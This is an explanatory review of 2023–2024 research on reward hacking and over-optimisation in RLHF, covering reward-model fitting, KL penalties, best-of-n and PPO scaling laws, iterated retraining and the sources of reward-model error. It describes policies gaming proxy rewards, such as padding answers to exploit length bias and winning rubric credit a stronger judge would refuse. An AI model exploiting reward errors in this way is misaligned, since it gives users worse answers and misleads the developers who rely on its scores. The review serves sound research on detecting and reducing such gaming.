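# Reward hacking and over-optimisation in RLHF: the research of 2023–2024, its diagnosis and its remedies

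## How language models are trained on learned rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second network scores highly. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places it between supervised fine-tuning and a newer stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

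In RLHF, a language model is trained against a second network, the reward model, which only approximates what people want. If the language model is trained hard enough, it can produce answers that score well but are not good. RLHF's developers recognised this problem early. In a group of papers from 2023 and 2024, researchers measured it, tried to explain it and proposed remedies. The papers all start from roughly the same training pipeline.

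### Demonstrations and preference pairs

OpenAI developed the pipeline in a series of papers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) tried it on story continuations and summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) scaled it up for summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models, to produce InstructGPT.

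A pretrained language model has learned to continue text, not to answer questions, so the first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model trains to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for this step. The resulting model is called the reference policy, written π_ref. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for what is being trained, which here is the language model viewed as a probability distribution that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y given a prompt x. Later training starts from the reference policy, and researchers use it as a fixed point to measure how far that training has moved the model.

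Training a model to imitate demonstrations has limits, because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. They also find choosing easier than grading. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people for absolute scores, but switched to comparisons after finding that people could not make fine distinctions consistently.

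The second step is to collect preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. The reward-model dataset covered 33,000 prompts. These labels are noisy, as two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, the same rate at which Stiennon and colleagues agreed among themselves when judging summaries.

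### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer removed. In place of that layer, which predicts the next word, it has one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. Nobody supplies the right value of that number. Training has to infer it from the pairs, and for this it needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

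$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses score the same, a labeller picks either with probability 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising

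$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l the one they rejected. Scoring the preferred response one point higher costs 0.31; scoring it one point lower costs 1.31.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding a quantity f(x) to every score, where f(x) can vary by prompt, changes neither that difference nor any predicted probability, so the original and shifted reward models fit the data equally well. A score of 4 on a cooking question and 2 on a tax question therefore does not mean that the cooking answer is better. The zero point is a convention. Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that the human demonstrations average zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the ambiguity is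 harmless for ordinary RLHF, since reward functions that differ only by an f(x) lead to the same optimal policy. It does cause difficulty when the scores of several reward models are averaged.

Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted labellers' choices with 72% accuracy for the labellers who supplied their training data and 70% for other labellers. Two labellers agree about as often, so there was little room to improve on this measure. But the measure covers responses like those in the training data, most of which came from supervised policies, and the next step produces a different kind of response.

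### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the language model. The reference policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques, which use extra computation for each query.

Although no parameter changes, best-of-n does change the distribution of responses the user sees, and the usual measure of that change is the KL divergence:

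$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-n, it can be calculated exactly if no two responses tie. A response that outscores a fraction u of the reference policy's output becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of that factor gives log n − (n−1)/n. This is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, best-of-n needs very many samples to move far from the reference policy.

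To go further, or to avoid paying for n responses on every query, developers train the policy itself. They could simply maximise the average score, but Ziegler and colleagues expected that to go badly even in a toy task where the reward was a classifier of positive sentiment: without a constraint, the policy would drift into incoherent text. They therefore charged the policy for moving away from the reference, and the charge has stayed in the recipe ever since. The resulting KL-penalised objective is

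$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The weight λ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from its starting model. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and to keep its responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. Ouyang and colleagues say they add it to reduce over-optimisation.

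This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference policy gives each response by exp(r/λ), then divides by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities again sum to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives λ log Z(x) − λ D_KL(π‖π*) for each prompt. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

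A very large λ keeps the optimal policy close to the reference policy, while a λ near zero puts almost all the probability on the responses the reward model scores highest. A response that has zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability at any λ. Because the reward enters through an exponential, if the reward model overrates a response by δ, the optimal policy multiplies that response's weight by an extra exp(δ/λ). With δ = 1 and λ = 0.2, this factor is about 148.

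Nobody can compute π* directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Most of the experiments from 2023 and 2024 approach it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO works in rounds. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each one, and the program subtracts λ log(π/π_ref), which is the KL penalty for that response. A further network, the value function, estimates the score that the policy could have expected. The advantage, Â, is positive where a response did better than this estimate and negative where it did worse. Training then raises the probability of the words (strictly, tokens, which are words or pieces of words) with a positive advantage and lowers the others, by maximising the average of

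$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability at the start of the round. With ε = 0.2, say, a good token brings no further gain once its probability has risen by a fifth. Without some such limit, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, a single update could be far too large.

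Clipping compares the policy with its version from one round earlier, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty instead compares the policy with π_ref and grows with the total distance between them.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or PPO. They rearranged the closed-form solution to express the reward r as λ log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which can then be written in terms of the policy and π_ref instead of the reward.

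### When the score and the quality part ways

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. The reference policy gives a two-line answer 90% of the time and a padded, page-long one 10% of the time. The short answer is better, but the reward model scores the long one a point higher. Longer answers in the preference data usually contained more, and labellers usually chose them, so the reward model learned to treat length itself as a sign of quality. By the closed-form solution, a policy trained with λ = 1 gives the padded answer 23% of the time, rising to 45% with λ = 0.5 and 94% with λ = 0.2. As λ falls, the average score rises and the answers get worse, even though the optimiser optimises its objective correctly.

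Real policies also drift this way, though less absurdly. Stiennon and colleagues' models learned to write longer summaries, and length accounted for part of their success with human judges. Even after a correction for length, judges preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time.

Training maximises the proxy reward, written r̃, which in RLHF is usually a reward model's output. The gold reward, r*, is whatever stands for true quality in an experiment. The egg example defines it by assumption. Real experiments need a gold reward that can be queried thousands of times, and human labels are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a larger reward model in place of human judges, and many later papers did the same. A gold reward can therefore differ from true quality, even when it comes from human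 labels. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers liked the results, possibly because some of them used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

Over-optimisation is the measured pattern in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward stalls or falls. It differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that an over-optimised policy does get better at earning proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy was the wrong target. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors, such as padding an answer.

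Reward hacking and over-optimisation are different. A policy can pad its answers while they still improve on balance, and a researcher can watch the proxy and gold curves separate without knowing which behaviour is responsible. The literature does not always use the terms so precisely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used "reward hacking" very broadly, for cases such as a cleaning robot that makes messes to earn reward for clearing them up. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies in the set in strictly opposite order. If the set includes every policy that chooses at random among its actions, the paper shows that only a constant reward function avoids the problem. Practically any reward model therefore counts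 as hackable, so the label cannot distinguish good reward models from bad ones.

More recent papers still differ in how they use "over-optimisation" and "reward hacking". *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats them as one phenomenon, which it limits to cases where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. That definition would exclude cases where true reward only stalls. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list over-optimisation among half a dozen synonyms and related terms for reward hacking. Many of the papers from 2023 and 2024 also use the two terms interchangeably, so a reported reduction in "reward hacking" may be based only on the curves for proxy and true reward, without any examination of the policy's behaviour.

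The remedies in those papers differ mainly in which part of the pipeline they change. The table groups the main papers by that part, including some that diagnose a problem there without fixing it.

| Where the paper intervenes | Papers |
|---|---|
| The reward model | *ODIN* (2024); *InfoRM* (2024); *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) |
| The combination of several reward models or their scores | *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023); *Helping or Herding?* (2023); *WARM* (2024) |
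| The objective | *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023); *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024); *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) |
| The policy's movement | *Correlated Proxies* (2024); *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) |
| Training without a separate reward model | *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023); *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024); *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) |

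## How over-optimisation is measured

To detect over-optimisation, researchers need a policy's answers to be evaluated by a judge other than the reward model it was trained on, most obviously people. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarising policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred them far less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. Summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference policy were long, poor and full of quirks, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

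Every point on such a curve needs new human labels, and detecting small differences between policies takes many of them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a method that needs fewer new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained separate reward models on the two halves, optimised policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. However, two models trained on the same kind of data can make the same mistakes, which this test cannot detect.

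### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues built for InstructGPT. Their study came out in October 2022 and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023.

In the experiment, a fine-tuned GPT-3 model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt. The gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers held back a tenth for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against each proxy by best-of-n or PPO, and the gold model scored their responses.

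The proxies are deliberately much smaller than the gold model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), who borrow this set-up in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that the size difference imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully.

Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

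Researchers can estimate the average gold score of best-of-n sampling for every n up to N from a single pool of N responses, without repeating the experiment for each n. They rank the responses by proxy score and calculate how often each would have the highest proxy score in a random draw of n. For the response in place i, counting from the bottom, this probability is C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities and adding them up gives an unbiased estimate.

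Results for individual prompts are much noisier than the averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples it picked a sentence about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 samples it picked a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly higher than the right answer. The gold model makes mistakes too, and Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

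### The two fitted laws

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward R followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

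In both, α stands for the benefit of moving away from the initial policy and β for how quickly that benefit wears off. The researchers fit both coefficients to data, separately for each method, and the values depend on the reward model. (Gao and colleagues link α and β to different varieties of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.)

Bai and colleagues had noticed that reward-model scores rose almost linearly with √KL, and a little algebra fills in their explanation for the square root. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each response y by 1 + εh(y), where h averages zero under the initial policy and ε is small. Average reward then changes by ε·E[r·h], which is proportional to ε. The KL divergence is about ½ε²·E[h²], because its first-order terms cancel. Reward therefore grows in proportion to √KL while the changes are small. *Revisiting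 scaling laws for reward optimization* has since proved a related upper bound. If gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy with a divergence of K can improve on the initial policy by more than σ√(2K).

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence with the formula KL = log n − (n−1)/n, which they took from Stiennon and colleagues. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives an upper bound rather than the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n always returns the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

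The formula's error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. So the formula is a close approximation when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. For n = 60,000, the bound is small only if every response has a probability well below one in seven billion. That is plausible for a long paragraph but not for an answer like "A sponge". The best-of-n law still describes how gold reward varies with n, since the formula depends on n alone. Comparisons with the divergence of a PPO policy, which researchers estimate from samples, are less reliable.

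The evidence for the best-of-n law is unusually good because the law predicted results beyond the data used to choose its form. Gao and colleagues chose the form after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The law for reinforcement learning has weaker support. Curves fitted to early training did extrapolate to later training, but in this case the researchers had not fixed the law's form in advance. The law also cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gives a finite slope, but the resulting curves extrapolated substantially worse. The researchers also tried power laws, but these needed an extra parameter, and the best fits had such small exponents that they came close to the logarithm anyway.

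This example uses invented coefficients to show how differently the two laws behave. For best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.2, and for reinforcement learning, α = 1 and β = 0.3. Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives its peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) = 2.5 | e^(α/β − 1) ≈ 10.3 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats | about 106 nats |
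| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) = 1.25 | βd ≈ 3.1 |
| Distance at which gold reward is back to zero | α/β = 5 | e^(α/β) ≈ 28 |

The best-of-n peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing all the benefit would take 25 nats, or roughly 200 billion samples, so a user would run out of money long before reaching that point. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each training step starts from the policy that the last one produced. A long enough run can pass the peak and leave the policy worse than it was at the start.

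### What moves the peak

Developers benefit from knowing what makes the peak higher or later. Gao and colleagues first varied the size of the reward model, keeping a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons throughout. Larger reward models gave higher peaks, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Both coefficients changed under best-of-n, but under reinforcement learning a single α fitted every size and only β changed, falling as the reward model grew.

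A small fall in β matters more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, because the peak distance in reinforcement learning depends exponentially on β. In the invented example, cutting β by a sixth, from 0.3 to 0.25, moves the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 20 and raises it from 3.1 to 5.0. The same proportional cut in the best-of-n example raises the peak only from 1.25 to 1.5.

More preference data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Gao and colleagues checked whether these models had trained for too few steps. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons took the same number of steps and gave 0.655. Extra steps therefore helped very little without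 new comparisons. The threshold was not noticeably lower for larger reward models, though the researchers mention that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and could be a quirk of the set-up.

They found no clean law for how α and β depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplied one in September 2026. Its experiments use a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each proxy grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0%, √M 80% and M itself 57%. In two of the noisy-label tests, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M). The evidence that returns to data diminish very fast is therefore stronger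 than the evidence for the square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, √(log M) grows by 40%.

The theory behind the formula treats optimisation as picking a winner. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If the comparisons carry no information about any other response, the policy can at best choose the best response among those 2M, and the expected maximum of N independent draws from a normal distribution grows like √(2 log N). This gives the limit

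$$\text{gain in gold reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where K is the divergence allowed and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The practical advice that follows is to let K grow with log M: doubling the data justifies about 0.7 nats more movement. Moving further gives the policy nothing more to gain and exposes it to the proxy's errors. The assumption about other responses is a strange one, since the point of a reward model is to generalise to responses that nobody compared. The good fit is surprising for that reason. It also comes from best-of-n and from reweighting a fixed pool of responses, without any training of policies.

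Enlarging a reward model or training it on more data lowers its validation loss, which is its error on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or the amount of data used to train them. They found only weak evidence for this, and a later experiment counts against any general version of the idea. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge creative writing, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs of stories at every size, yet policies trained against the judges that answered at once reached the higher gold peak in seven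 of eight matched settings. In one case where policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained against the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the run, while the policy trained against the other judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the result, but accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicted how well a judge would work as a training signal.

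Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger one found the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical. Two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds three more from a different setting, in which a weak language model checks medical answers against a list of criteria. Policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all learned to win credit that a panel of stronger models would have refused, and the share of such credit grew at a comparable rate for each.

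### The KL penalty and the limits of KL as a yardstick

The standard defence against over-optimisation is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty weights λ, plotted gold reward against KL, and found that all the policies followed the same curve. A heavier penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the curve, which stopping the run early could also achieve. At the same KL, penalised policies earned more proxy reward with no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two was larger. The researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

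They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. PPO's clipping slows the growth of KL even at λ = 0. Clipping seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why. Bai and colleagues, who used a λ of only 0.001, also thought their penalty might be unnecessary.

Even if the penalty only works as early stopping, that is valuable, but it is hard to know when to stop. In the synthetic set-up, the gold curve shows where the peak is, whereas a developer training on human preferences sees only the proxy score, which rises both before and after the peak.

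KL divergence works well for tracking one method through training, but it cannot be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that, at equal average reward, labellers rated PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally good, although the PPO policies were further from the reference. Best-of-n's divergence grows only with log n, but Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

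Part of the explanation is that a policy can diverge from the initial policy without getting any better or worse. For example, a policy might learn to open every answer with a harmless phrase that the initial policy would use once in a million answers, and otherwise stay the same. Its KL divergence would be log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, which is more than for best-of-60,000, but its answers would be just as good as before. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

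Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL brings the curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n much closer together, though some difference remains. Reinforcement learning at first needs more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaks higher. A claim that one method over-optimises less "at the same KL" may therefore reflect only how much proxy reward each method gains for that KL. The same caution applies to DPO, for which later work found similar curves that rise and then fall.

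### Collecting fresh labels

If a reward model fails on responses unlike its training data, one remedy is to retrain it on new comparisons of the policy's latest responses. Bai and colleagues called this iterated online RLHF. They believed their reward models were unreliable at high scores because the training data contained few high-scoring responses, which an optimised policy can readily supply.

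To check that the benefit did not come simply from more data, they compared two runs with equal amounts. One used 44,000 comparisons from their original collection. The other used about 15,000 each from the original collection, best-of-n responses and earlier RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

Gao and colleagues used their law to predict how much such a procedure should gain. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, so each round covers d/k. The gain from one round is

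$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

and adding up k of them gives

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

After k rounds, the gold reward is βd log k higher than after a single round. In the invented example, with β = 0.3 and d = 10.3, four rounds would add 4.3 to the single-round gold reward of 3.1. The gain shrinks with each round, from 0.69βd in the second to 0.41βd in the third and 0.29βd in the fourth.

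The formula cannot hold for every k, because the predicted reward would grow without limit along with log k. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the rounds became very short. The unlimited growth comes from the infinite slope at d = 0, where every new round starts. With the alternative form that uses log(1 + d), the total reward would level off at αd as the number of rounds grew. The prediction therefore depends most on the curve near d = 0, where the law is known to be wrong.

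Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter proxies. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice and the gold model labelled the pairs. They then trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. Most configurations used eight random seeds.

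Retraining greatly reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, gold reward became negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL when each round's policy restarted from the reference, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came by the third round. These diminishing returns roughly agree with the formula, but some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method the researchers tried.

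The way they ran the rounds mattered as much as the number of rounds. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest batch or a fixed-size sample. Some of that advantage must come from having more data, since the pool grew from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000, crossing the range where Gao and colleagues' reward models first became useful. But quantity is not the whole explanation, because proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy. That result agrees with Bai and colleagues' equal-data experiment.

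The other choice was which policy to start from in each round, and restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it could not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Averaging its parameters with those of earlier policies helped, but the most severely over-optimised runs still did not recover.

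This is hard to reconcile with the formula, which assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped. That arrangement failed in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Their best policies covered the whole distance again in every round, against a better reward model each time, so the gain came from changing the coefficients that the formula holds fixed. But their rounds were also long enough to pass the peak. A direct test of the formula would keep the total distance fixed and stop each round well before over-optimisation set in.

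Wolf and colleagues also argued that the usual comparison of average proxy and gold scores can miss disagreements about the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. They instead compared the full distributions of scores, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, the difference between the distributions shrank at first and then grew at high KL, even in later rounds where the averages looked close.

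Retraining can also reinforce a reward model's errors. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy produces the data from which the next reward model learns, and that this data can narrow to responses the current model overrates. In their simulations, errors were most likely to be reinforced when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one often prevented this. The simulations were small, and the main one trained the reward model on only the 50 latest samples, whereas pooled data worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

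*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a different drawback in experiments on policies that amplify a bias in their preference data. Over repeated rounds of retraining, the amplification faded, but so did part of the improvement in how often judges preferred the policy's answers. By then nearly all of the policy's responses carried the bias, so most new comparisons were between two biased answers. These comparisons no longer reinforced the bias, but the reward model could not learn from them to penalise it either.

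## Why optimisation finds the reward model's errors

The proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error, r̃ = r* + δ. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and an optimiser that uses only r̃ cannot separate the two cases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much. As the number of candidate responses grows, the highest-scoring one is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

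This explains why quality falls short of what the score predicts, but not why quality eventually gets worse. That depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes and which responses they affect.

### Where the errors come from

The papers trace over-optimisation to noisy labels, spurious features, underspecification and distribution shift.

Noisy labels do the most damage where comparisons are scarce. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If C wins, the training loss keeps falling as C's score rises above A's, because no other comparison involves C. The best-fitting gap between their scores is therefore infinite, and a policy trained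 on these scores chooses C. More comparisons between A and C would correct the mistake.

Noise is not necessary for over-optimisation, however. The labels that Gao and colleagues used contained no random mistakes, and gold reward still fell.

A spurious feature accompanies quality in the training data without causing it, as length did in the egg example. A policy can raise its score by adding words, which is easier than adding information.

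Underspecification means that the comparisons leave some scores undetermined. If a kind of response never appears in the data, reward models that fit the data equally well can score it very differently, as models trained from different random seeds do. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that δ can grow without limit even when the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum. Only errors that differ between responses to the same prompt are harmful.

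Training moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's data, so errors that were rare in that data become common. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this distribution shift can cause over-optimisation even with unlimited data. A reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere has to fit some responses better than others, and its training favours those the reference policy gives often. Different parameters would fit the trained policy's responses better, but training on more comparisons from the reference policy will not produce them.

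### Why noise alone cannot make quality fall

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy fails under optimisation: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not as exceptional at basketball as they are tall. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range where the correlation held. The tallest people in the world may have medical conditions that make sport difficult, so selecting too strongly for height could produce a worse team.

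In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal share a cause, but raising one does not raise the other. Length and quality, for example, can both come from informativeness. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this.

Gao and colleagues worked out what regressional Goodhart predicts. Suppose gold reward is normally distributed with mean μ, and the error δ is independent of it, normally distributed and zero on average. Then the average gold reward of responses with proxy score s is

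$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid \tilde r = s] \;=\; \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Var}(\delta)}$$

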